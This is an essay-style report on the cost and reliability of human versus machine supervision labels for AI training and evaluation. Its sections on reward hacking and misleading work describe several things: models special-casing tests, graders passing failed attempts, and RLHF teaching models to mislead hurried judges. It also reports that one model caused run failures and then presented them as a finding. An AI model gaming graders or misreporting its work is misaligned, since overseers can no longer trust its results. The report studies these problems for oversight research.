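A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. The researchers assumed a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. At those prices, $400 buys 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Almost all of the synthetic cost came from judging. Having the model write the helpfulness conversations cost $16, while judging them cost $1,053. Each pair received 32 votes, so a single vote cost about 0.03 cents, less than a hundredth of the price of a GPT-4 judgment in 2023.

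On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then it levelled off. One model, Olmo 3, got worse when the budget rose to $1,000. Its win rate fell from 88% to 79%, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. Human data made little difference up to $1,000, but at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. For example, Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.

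The quality of the human data also varied. Training on one dataset, in which preferences were inferred from Reddit votes, made all three models worse.

The human and synthetic data differ in their requests and answers as well as their labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. That would require people and a machine to judge the same pairs. An AI judge also produced the win rates, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI judge that labelled the training data. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by judging 50 comparisons per task themselves. Two of them agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries, while the AI judge agreed with each of them between 66% and 78% of the time. The check was small, but it gave no sign that the AI judge was much less reliable than a person.

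A buyer with a few hundred dollars therefore has little reason to order human preferences for everyday requests and short summaries. The case for human labels is stronger for expert work. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on the decisions of European executives and found that human evaluation was the best way to assess the models' open-ended answers. The study's one AI judge showed biases that other researchers had reported. AI judges are known to favour long answers, lists and their own output, regardless of quality.

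### The human labels that remain

Checking whether an AI judge is good enough takes human labels. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues look for ways to use fewer, because expert labels are expensive in fields such as clinical writing. Some evaluations already use few human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 cases of code quality, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

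This fixed cost means that machine labels pay only above a certain volume. If F is the cost of setting up and checking the judge, h the price of a human label and m the price of a machine label, the machine is cheaper once the number of labels exceeds

F / (h − m)

Suppose a buyer needs 500 human labels at $1.30 each to check a judge whose labels cost 1 cent each. F is then $650, and the break-even point is 504 labels. When machine labels are almost free, the break-even point is roughly the number of human labels needed for the check. A buyer who wants 200 verdicts on an unusual kind of contract may as well have people give them all. This follows from simple arithmetic, but *SUN* (2026) finds the same pattern for demonstrations that teach robots. Training the automatic collector cost $6.95 per task on average, and the machine became cheaper than a human operator after 16 to 57 successful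 demonstrations.

Human examples can also be a small share of a training set without much loss. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human-made examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, runs that mixed the two sources mostly scored below the better source alone. But Banerjee and colleagues held spending constant, whereas Ashok and May replaced human examples one for one, so the synthetic examples saved Ashok and May money.

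### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Testing a new model requires a more accurate judge than training does. A reward model can learn from noisy labels, as InstructGPT's did, but a test has to measure differences of a few percentage points between good models. An AI judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. If the agreement rate is all we know about the judge, we can be certain it ranks two models correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

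The error can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks answers to two-option questions by comparing them with its own, and the models under test correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those additional correct answers as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score.

Statisticians can correct for errors in machine labels by combining many of them with a few expert labels. Suppose an AI judge passes 85% of a very large set of answers. On a random sample that experts have also marked, the experts' pass rate is 5 percentage points higher than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 90%. The accuracy of this estimate depends mostly on the expert-marked sample, which is used to measure the judge's error. If the judge's verdicts closely match the experts', the difference between them varies little from answer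 to answer, and a small sample is enough.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can save. If experts alone need n labels to reach a given accuracy, then with unlimited machine labels the best correction still needs

n × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. By the theorem, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. An evaluation that needed 1,000 expert labels therefore still needs at least 500, however many machine labels the developer adds.

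The table applies the formula to a model that gets 90% of its answers right. The four judges are invented.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes nine answers in ten at random | 82% | 1,000 |
| Passes 90% of right answers, rejects 60% of wrong ones | 87% | 824 |
| Rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones | 90% | 556 |
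| Rejects every wrong answer and a tenth as many right ones | 99% | 101 |

The random judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and gets the average score exactly right, but it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed, because its verdicts don't depend on whether a particular answer is correct. The third judge shows why the limit is one half. It makes as many mistakes as the model, so when it rejects an answer, the mistake is as likely to be its own as the model's, and only an expert can tell which.

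The last judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the number of labels can fall by a factor of up to 2/ε, which is 20 here. A developer could have such a judge if checking the work is much easier than doing it, or if a much stronger model is available to judge an old or cheap one.

If a laboratory's newest model is the strongest in existence, no stronger model can judge it, and on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, using a machine judge no longer greatly reduces the number of expert labels needed. This problem recurs with each new model. A judge that could evaluate last year's models with 100 expert labels may need 500 or more for this year's.

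The researchers compared the theorem with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving was often far below half, and it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on the choice of models. It also applies to human judges, so crowdworkers who are right less often than the model they are judging face the same limit as a weak AI judge.

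The theorem assumes that the developer knows nothing in advance about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds information about those rates into the estimate, which can save more labels if the information is right. But that information usually comes from earlier expert labels, and a judge's error rates on older models may not hold for a new one that makes different mistakes. The theorem also applies only to measuring an average score, not to training. The same kind of work can therefore fall below the lower limit when a developer buys training labels and inside the human-label range when it tests its best model.

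### Programs that test the result

A program can avoid this limit because it does not have to be good at the task. It runs or inspects the finished work and outputs a pass, a fail or a score. A unit test for a sorting function, for example, supplies a jumbled list and compares the output with the correctly sorted list. The test takes a fraction of a second, so the developer can run it on every attempt the model makes.

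The human's job is to decide what counts as success and write the test. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReSyn* that for many tasks, writing a verifier is easier than writing out solutions. A person who could not schedule 200 flights can still write a program that checks whether any two use the same gate at the same time. In the *ReSyn* method, models generate the verifiers too.

Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest case of machine labels replacing human ones. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean verifies a statement in full, whereas unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The checker can grade a student exercise without a human marker, and it can just as easily grade a research-level proof that no buyer would have paid specialists to read.

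A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In the proof assistant Lean, natural numbers start at zero and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove that n − (n + 1) is never negative. The proof is correct, but the statement doesn't mean what it would in ordinary mathematics, where n − (n + 1) is −1. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because they make any statement provable.

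Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof, although a statement that rests on long chains of new definitions can require a specialist. Specialists need to agree on the wording of a famous conjecture only once, and the same statement can then be used for every attempted proof. If a machine translates thousands of textbook problems into Lean, nobody will read them all. A model that trains on a mistranslated problem still learns from valid proofs, but a score on the translated problems is less trustworthy because it may count successes on statements that are easier than the originals.

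### Machine-written tasks

Many computer tasks have no built-in test of success, such as changing every heading in a presentation to the right font. In *ScaleCUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes such tasks together with programs to grade them. One AI agent reads documentation, explores a running desktop and proposes a task with its grader. A second checks whether the instructions are clear and the grader's logic is sound. A third acts on the desktop to test whether the goal is reachable and the grader responds correctly. Tasks that fail go back for revision.

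The system also adapts tasks to the model in training. When the model fails a task, the system finds the step where the model went wrong and turns the intermediate goals into easier tasks. When the model succeeds, the system combines several related tasks into a harder one. Both changes bring tasks closer to a difficulty the model can learn from.

Each accepted task cost between $0.93 and $1.01. The system produced more than 24,000 candidates, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter and went into the final training pool. If the price applies to all the candidates, each task in the final pool cost about $8. Both figures are far below what firms charge for tasks that people build. With this system and a more efficient training method, a model with 9 billion weights went from 44% to 69% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people score 72%.

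*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar price, $0.60 for each task with a recorded attempt, by having agents do short, easy jobs in sequence and then describing the sequence as a single long task. The long task is harder to solve than it was to make. In comparable collections, people had spent between 2 and 17 hours on a task.

Other methods differ in what they need from people. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from only a task definition. Its system uses retrieved documents to write questions and answers, and adjusts the difficulty to what the model can solve. *Golden Goose* (2026) turns internet text that has no checkable answer into gradable tasks without using experts. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) generates new problems from existing hard ones, at a level that suits the model.

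A buyer choosing between machine-written and human-written tasks needs to know their value as well as their price. In *Trading Human Curation for Synthetic Augmentation in RLVR*, Akshansh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) measured how well machine-written tasks substitute for human-written ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic grader scores a model's attempts. They started with a small set of human-written tasks, generated variants, and kept those that passed filters fixed in advance. They then trained models on collections with different shares of variants. Using variants instead of more human-written tasks preserved average performance on ten benchmarks not used in training.

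Akshansh and colleagues' cost-adjusted rate of exchange measures how much more improvement a dollar buys when spent on variants instead of human-written tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that five variants improve a model as much as one human-written task. If the human-written task costs 20 times as much as a variant, a dollar spent on variants buys four times as much improvement. If it costs only seven times as much, the advantage falls to 1.4. Akshansh and colleagues put the rate between 1.4 and 11.6 across the range of relative costs they considered plausible. Variants were the better buy throughout that range, but by an uncertain margin. These estimates apply to variants of good human-written tasks, so a buyer with none to start from cannot assume the same return.

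A task's low price can also be misleading, because running the task costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values a million tokens of model output (a token is a word or part of one) at $15, and estimates that a typical attempt at an advanced task uses about 100,000 tokens. One attempt costs $1.50, and 64 attempts cost $96. A developer who saves money on a faulty task can lose much more on the computing it wastes. Mechanize sells RL tasks and benefits from high prices, but its argument holds as long as the computing for a task costs much more than the task itself, so cheaper computing would weaken it.

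### Easy to verify, easy to train

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and that this matters a great deal now that reinforcement learning works in general. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

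*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists Wei's five conditions for a task to be easy to verify. The task has an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely follows true quality, and the score ranks answers by degree instead of only passing or failing them. People can often create these conditions in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or a good set of tests for a program. But checking every fact in an essay takes longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that occurs to someone in a moment may take years to test.

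The evidence fits well with the claim that machine labels first replace human labels where automatic grading is inexpensive and reliable. Mathematics and programming have such graders, and automatic rewards have been most useful there. The claim also explains why the level of difficulty below which human labels are no longer needed rises unevenly across tasks. A proof checker can replace human labels for formal proofs of any difficulty, while judging whether a condolence letter is tactful is much easier but still depends on taste.

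Wei's law generalises from examples, and nobody has measured the proportion it describes. Ease of checking is not enough, because a model that never solves a task gets no useful signal even from a perfect grader. A task also does not have to meet all five conditions. InstructGPT improved by training on human preferences, even though two contractors often disagreed about them. The most serious difficulty is with the condition that the result should follow true quality, because a grader may meet it before training and stop meeting it once a model trains against that grader.

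### Learning to satisfy the grader

Training rewards any output that passes the automated check, so if a model happens on a form of reward hacking, training makes it more common. A model asked to fix a program might add special cases for the inputs in the tests, or a model might write longer answers because the AI judge scores them higher.

The graders of machine-written tasks sometimes pass failed attempts. Lv and colleagues had experts review 160 attempts, and the grading programs matched the experts' verdicts on 82.5% of them. The programs had passed 11 of the 43 attempts that the experts considered failures, or about a quarter. In Xie and colleagues' system, an AI model does the grading. When the researchers altered successful attempts so that they narrowly missed the goal, for example by saving a file under a slightly wrong name, the grader still passed 12% of them.

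Such audits cover only the attempts a model makes at the time, and training changes those attempts. Suppose an honest approach to a task succeeds 10% of the time, and a shortcut that fools the grader succeeds 90% of the time. At first the model tries the shortcut in only 1% of its attempts, so the grader wrongly passes about 0.9% of all attempts and looks very accurate. Suppose each round of training then makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it was rewarded. The shortcut's share rises from 1% to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. By then the grader is wrongly passing 79% of all attempts, although the grader itself has not changed. Real training moves in smaller steps and developers take precautions, but the example shows why a grader's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards.

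Developers can write stricter tests, hide them from the model, limit how far it drifts from an earlier version, or combine several graders that fail in different ways. None of these methods shows whether the model has found a shortcut that nobody anticipated. To find out, someone has to read attempts that passed, throughout training. If 1% of passes are false, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of coming across at least one false pass. Experts can read that many even when the model makes millions of attempts, provided that they can recognise a false pass.

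## Where unaided experts stop judging reliably

A single expert often misjudges whether an attempt at a hard task should pass, and the usual remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority verdict. A few experts are enough when each is nearly always right, but the number needed for a reliable verdict grows without limit as each expert's accuracy falls toward 50%.

### How many votes a verdict takes

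Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a proof is valid, and each judge is right with probability p. Count a right vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average vote is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and its variance is 4p(1 − p). If n judges vote independently, their total averages n(2p − 1), with a standard deviation of √(4np(1 − p)). The majority is wrong when the total falls below zero. The total roughly follows a bell curve, so to keep the chance of error at 5%, its average has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving for n gives

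n ≈ 2.7 × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645. As p approaches one half, 4p(1 − p) stays close to 1, and the number of votes grows as 1/(2p − 1)². If the judges' advantage over a coin flip halves, the buyer needs about four times as many of them.

The table assumes each vote costs $50. The first three rows use exact probabilities because the bell curve is a poor approximation for so few votes.

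| Chance that one judge is right | Votes needed for a 5% error | Cost of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | $150 |
| 80% | 7 | $350 |
| 70% | 17 | $850 |
| 60% | about 65 | about $3,300 |
| 55% | about 270 | about $13,500 |
| 51% | about 6,800 | about $340,000 |

A weaker judge raises the number of votes needed much more than a stricter error standard does. Cutting the allowed error from 5% to 1% roughly doubles the number, while a fall in the judge's accuracy, p, from 70% to 60% almost quadruples it.

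In the formula, the upper limit depends on the checking budget. If a buyer will pay $1,000 for a verdict, the limit is where a single expert is right about 67% of the time. At $2,000 that figure falls to about 63%, and at $4,000 to about 59%.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved a more general result for crowdworkers of unequal ability. They describe a crowd by its collective quality, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all the workers. To keep the chance of error below ε, a buyer needs a number of labels per task proportional to

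(1/q) × log(1/ε)

In the worst case, no way of assigning tasks or combining answers improves on this by more than a constant factor. If all the workers are equally good, q is (2p − 1)², as in the vote formula.

When judges are not equally reliable, a simple majority vote can waste most of the money spent on them. Suppose one judge in ten is always right and the other nine guess. A judge picked at random is right 55% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 270 judges to be fairly sure of the right answer. A buyer who knew which judges were reliable would need only 22 votes, enough to be fairly sure of including one of them. Buyers don't know this in advance, but they can estimate it from how often each person agrees with the others across many tasks. Karger and colleagues give an algorithm that weights votes this way. They tested it on 28 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who judged which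 of two colours was closer to a third, and it began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per task.

The algorithm helps when some of the judges can do the task. If every judge is right 55% of the time, q is 0.01 and there is nobody to give more weight to. A buyer near the upper limit therefore gains more from finding one person who understands the work than from collecting more votes from people who don't. Offering the same people more money may not help either. Karger and colleagues cite research in which higher pay on crowdwork platforms brought faster answers but not better ones.

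### Mistakes that judges share

Both formulas assume that judges make mistakes independently, but experts with the same training often don't. Suppose nine questions in ten are fair, and each judge gets them right 75% of the time. The tenth is misleading, for instance because the work contains an error that looks like standard practice, and each judge gets it right only 25% of the time. Judges are then right 70% of the time overall, so according to the table, 17 votes should reduce the error to 5%, but here they leave it at 11%. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right on the fair questions but more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones, so no number of judges can bring the error below 10%.

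A buyer who looks only at the votes cannot see the problem, because a near-unanimous wrong verdict looks just like a near-unanimous right one.

Training on human approval could make misleading work more common, since it rewards whatever the judges accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to win human approval for short programs and for answers to questions about long passages, then gave people a few minutes to judge the work. After training, judges approved more of the work, but no more of it was correct. They accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs. The models are now old and the judges were in a hurry, so the experiment does not show that an expert with enough time would fall for the same answers. It does give a reason to expect judges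 to share mistakes, because training on the approval of hurried readers favours the errors that hurried readers miss.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Researchers seldom know how often experts are right, because an expert's verdict is usually the best one available. They can measure how often two experts agree. If two equally good judges make independent mistakes on a question with two answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

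agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

In GDPval, a test built from professionals' own work, graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, which implies that a single grader is right about 82% of the time. At that accuracy, it takes five graders to get the chance of a wrong verdict down to 5%. GDPval used three per sample, which leaves an error of about 8%. This conversion is rough because Patwardhan and colleagues allowed ties and counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Graders' true accuracy could also be lower, since shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

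Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could most easily tell from a professional's. If agreement fell to 60% for a better model, p would be about 72% and a verdict would take 13 graders. Some of that fall would not be the graders' fault, because when a model's spreadsheet is as good as the professional's, there is no right answer.

Experts agree far more often about specific facts. *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, used the same measure of agreement as GDPval but had raters check whether the work met individual criteria, such as a computed value within a stated tolerance or a required field. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Much of the difference from GDPval comes from what the raters were asked to judge. An accountant can quickly confirm that a total is correct and still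 be unsure which of two reports would serve the client better.

Studies of exam marking also find that markers agree more when a criterion is explicit. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, markers agreed more about whether a student had recognised a standard relationship than about criteria that required them to interpret a long piece of reasoning. The AI markers had the same difficulty. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) is a partial exception. Its human raters disagreed about most of the individual criteria for students' economics answers, but agreed more about overall performance. One plausible reason is that a total combines several judgments, so a rater who is harsh on one criterion and lenient on another ends up close to a colleague who did the reverse.

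Scores can vary enormously when graders don't share criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics for business cases, and their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%.

Experts can also agree often just because most of the items they judge have the same answer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual comments, some by human reviewers and some by AI, from peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists judged each of 908 comments and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether the comment was correct. But most comments were correct. Two people who each marked a random 89% of the comments as correct would agree about 80% of the time.

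Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Gwet's AC1, which assumes fewer chance agreements, was 0.82. Kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, so the true level probably lies between the two. The scientists agreed less often on whether a criticism was significant than on whether it was true. The significance question had three possible answers, and they chose the same one 60% of the time, with neither measure above 0.44.

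### The hours in a grade, and errors in the answer key

The GDPval tasks that experts graded would take a professional 9.5 hours on average. Each comparison took about an hour, roughly a ninth of that time. Five comparisons, enough for a fairly reliable verdict, take more than half of it. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used to value the tasks, an hour costs about $42 and five comparisons cost more than $200.

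Research takes longer to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, written with the papers' original authors, contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, or about 416 for each paper. Splitting the grading this way made each judgment easy, but an expert still needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. An AI judge did it for about $66, less than many experts would charge for one hour, so the researchers used the AI judge for their main results.

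Test developers prefer to collect expert judgment once, by having experts write questions with known answers. Those answers are still human judgments, and some are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by specialists in many fields, came out in early 2025. The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse later examined its text-only biology and chemistry questions and reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. In the exam makers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The makers had told the original reviewers that they need not fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for questions designed to be as hard as possible.

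Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath had a lower error rate. When the test appeared in 2024, a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

Errors in an answer key do little harm while models are weak, but the experts who write the key have to be more accurate as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. A model that scores 10% has got most of the questions wrong regardless. If a model scores 90%, up to half of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. A perfect model would score 95%, so a model that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the experts' errors.

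Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives another reason that traditional tests are running out. Developers used to write text-only problems that experts could solve in a few hours and that were easy to grade, but models now do too well on them. The essay suggests borrowing judges from places where people already evaluate one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', using methods they had refined over decades. Law reviews and short-story competitions could also judge AI work this way. Another option is to pose unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, so no expert has to judge the answer.

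Neither option covers ordinary professional or research work, which testers are finding harder to evaluate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Faults that experts still find

The best models' work is not generally beyond human judges. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help.

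The two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe some of the faults, none of them subtle. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and shown many examples of Epoch's style, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

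The result was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. High benchmark scores therefore did not mean that a model's work met the standard expected of a person.

This is good evidence that much professional work by the strongest models still lies inside the human-label range. But it comes from a few tasks at one small organisation, and the graders did the same kind of work themselves, so conditions for judging were about as favourable as they get. The list of faults they found doesn't show how many they missed. Hong and colleagues dropped one earlier task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, not because staff could no longer judge the work.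 Epoch now partly automates that task.

Scientists have also shown that they can anticipate the flaws in difficult work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on open research problems. Scientists wrote rubrics before seeing the papers, then reviewed the papers themselves. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses they found. The weaknesses the rubrics missed were concentrated in the papers that drew the most criticism, and some involved qualities that are hard to put into a criterion, such as whether a paper builds on earlier work or merely cites it.

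### Whether checking is easier than doing

How far people can reliably judge work beyond their own abilities depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. AI researchers have argued for years about the size of this difference, because many plans for supervising advanced AI assume it is large.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training from human feedback, and Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, both defended the assumption that work is easier to judge than to produce. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued from experience in research that people can recognise good ideas they would not have had. Leike gave everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can see who won a match they could not have played in, and customers can compare two telephones they could not have built. A reviewer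 may spend a few hours on a paper that took its authors months.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied in the same year with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Computer science has a clear case where verification is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops by keeping it simple, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth has also used the example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm air into the building from outside. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and give it good reviews, and many never notice the warm air coming in.

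The two sides are partly answering different questions. Christiano and Leike are talking about typical work, where someone looking for a fault has a fair chance of seeing it. Wentworth is concerned with faults that buyers don't know to look for, which are the ones left after training removes the visible ones. The telephone and the air conditioner are both consumer products, but they differ in whether ordinary use reveals the problem.

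The measurements support Christiano and Leike's claim that judging work takes less time than doing it, but the gap is smaller than Leike's examples suggest. In GDPval, one comparison took about a ninth as long as the task, but a reliable verdict took more than half as long. Choosing the better of two reports is also easier than establishing that either is correct. Peer review is quick compared with research, but reviewers disagree a good deal about what matters.

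Even if checking work always took much less time than doing it, there would still be an upper limit on the size of the tasks people could check. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work. Work that would have taken a person 10 hours then needs an hour of checking, but work that would have taken 1,000 hours needs 100, which must still fit within the buyer's budget. As AI takes on longer projects, checking time grows in proportion. Checking looks cheap compared with paying a person to do the work, but that comparison loses its relevance when no person was going to do it.

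If the problem is that the producer chooses the form of the work, as Wentworth's objection suggests, the buyer can insist on a form that is easier to check, such as a short program instead of a long one, a calculation with every step shown, or a proof in a formal language. These requirements make the work slower or more expensive, but machine labour is becoming cheaper much faster than expert time.

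### Too difficult to judge, or too much of it

Work can be beyond what unaided experts can judge reliably either because no available expert is able to judge it (a failure of competence) or because there is more of it than experts have time for (a failure of volume). If a good expert can reliably judge a single item when given unlimited time, the problem is volume rather than competence.

In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the 800 or so submitted to earlier editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work.

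The video requirement suggests that reviewers can no longer rely on authors to have checked their own proofs. An author who had spent months on a proof had usually checked most of it before anyone else read it. If AI writes the proof and the author does not follow it, reviewers have twice as many papers and must do the first careful reading themselves. A specialist with enough time could still judge most of these papers, so the shortage is of reviewers' time. The video moves some of the checking back to authors, the only group that grows with the number of papers.

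Reviewers can become less competent when they have too little time. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time with an hour for each paper, and 70% of the time with half an hour. A reliable verdict then takes seven one-hour reviews, or seven hours in total, but 17 half-hour reviews, or eight and a half hours. A conference that responds to a surge in submissions by hurrying its reviewers may need more reviewing time in total, or, if it keeps the same number of reviewers for each paper, will make more mistakes.

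AI-written software can still require a lot of human attention. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Some of that involvement is design rather than checking, but the need for it limits how many changes a team can handle, even if the code is not too difficult to read. If a team makes 100 changes a day and people attend to 88, the same people could attend to fewer than 9% of 1,000 changes. The team could make that many changes only if it hired many more people or if most changes became safe to accept unseen.

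Failures of competence are harder to observe, because a judge who misses a fault doesn't know it. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains the general problem using the well-documented example of chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a computer's moves, and their grades would have matched the strength of the programs. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the winning ones. About ten years later, every serious engine was better than any person, and a human grade for a move meant little. People could still track the engines' progress by having them play one another and ranking them by the results.

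Most work has no contest to show whether an AI system or a human expert is right. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. The radiologists' labels count this as a mistake, so the system looks worse than one that detects only what they do. A doctor might diagnose the patient a year later, but only someone who goes back to the old scans will learn that the system was right. For treatment, even this later check may be impossible. If doctors reject an unusual prescription because it looks wrong to them, the patient never takes it, so there is no outcome that could correct the label.

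Outcomes can eventually settle some questions beyond the experts' competence, if people act on the AI's advice in enough cases to compare the results and someone records them.

### Tastes and values

People cannot be less competent than a machine on some questions, because the questions are about their own responses. If a publisher wants to know which of two covers readers like better, the readers' choices are the answer. A model may predict those choices more accurately than any editor, but if it predicts that readers will like the blue cover and they like the red one, it is wrong. Karger and colleagues mention this case as one justification for assuming that crowdworkers are right more often than not, since a buyer may define the correct label as the one that most of the crowd would give.

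Pooling votes then estimates a larger group's opinion from a sample, as an election poll does, rather than correcting mistakes. By the same formula, when 55% of readers prefer the red cover, a buyer needs about 270 votes to be 95% sure of naming the majority's favourite. The other 45% have not made an error, and a model trained on the majority's choice will serve them badly. Some of the disagreement among expert graders probably also comes from differing preferences rather than mistakes. The business graders whose scores ranged from 0% to 100% had each decided for themselves what a good answer should contain.

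Readers define the right answer when the question is which cover they prefer, but a publisher may not pay for their labels. Once a model predicts most readers' choices, the publisher can use its predictions instead, and the question falls below the lower limit. Human labels are still needed to check the predictions and to follow changes in taste, which old labels don't capture, but both take far fewer labels than asking readers about every cover.

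Many important questions combine a value with a fact, and people have authority only over the value. A patient can say whether an extra year of life would be worth constant nausea, but has no special authority on how likely a treatment is to bring that year. A label that records only which treatment the patient chose mixes the patient's values with their beliefs about the odds. If an AI system has described those odds misleadingly, the choice is still the patient's own, but it is poor evidence of what the patient values. To use such labels safely, a developer has to ask about the values separately or establish the facts first, and the facts may be beyond what unaided experts can judge reliably.

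## The price of human supervision data

AI developers have automated many of the judgments that almost anyone could make, so they increasingly pay for the time of lawyers, doctors and engineers. Buyers and sellers publish little about this market, so most of the available figures come from job advertisements, leaked documents, interviews and the sellers themselves.

### From quick comparisons to professional work

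*Feeding the machine*, a feature article from December 2025, reports that investors and insiders roughly estimated that developers spent more than $10 billion on data that year, with about five companies doing most of the buying. The article notes that there are no good statistics.

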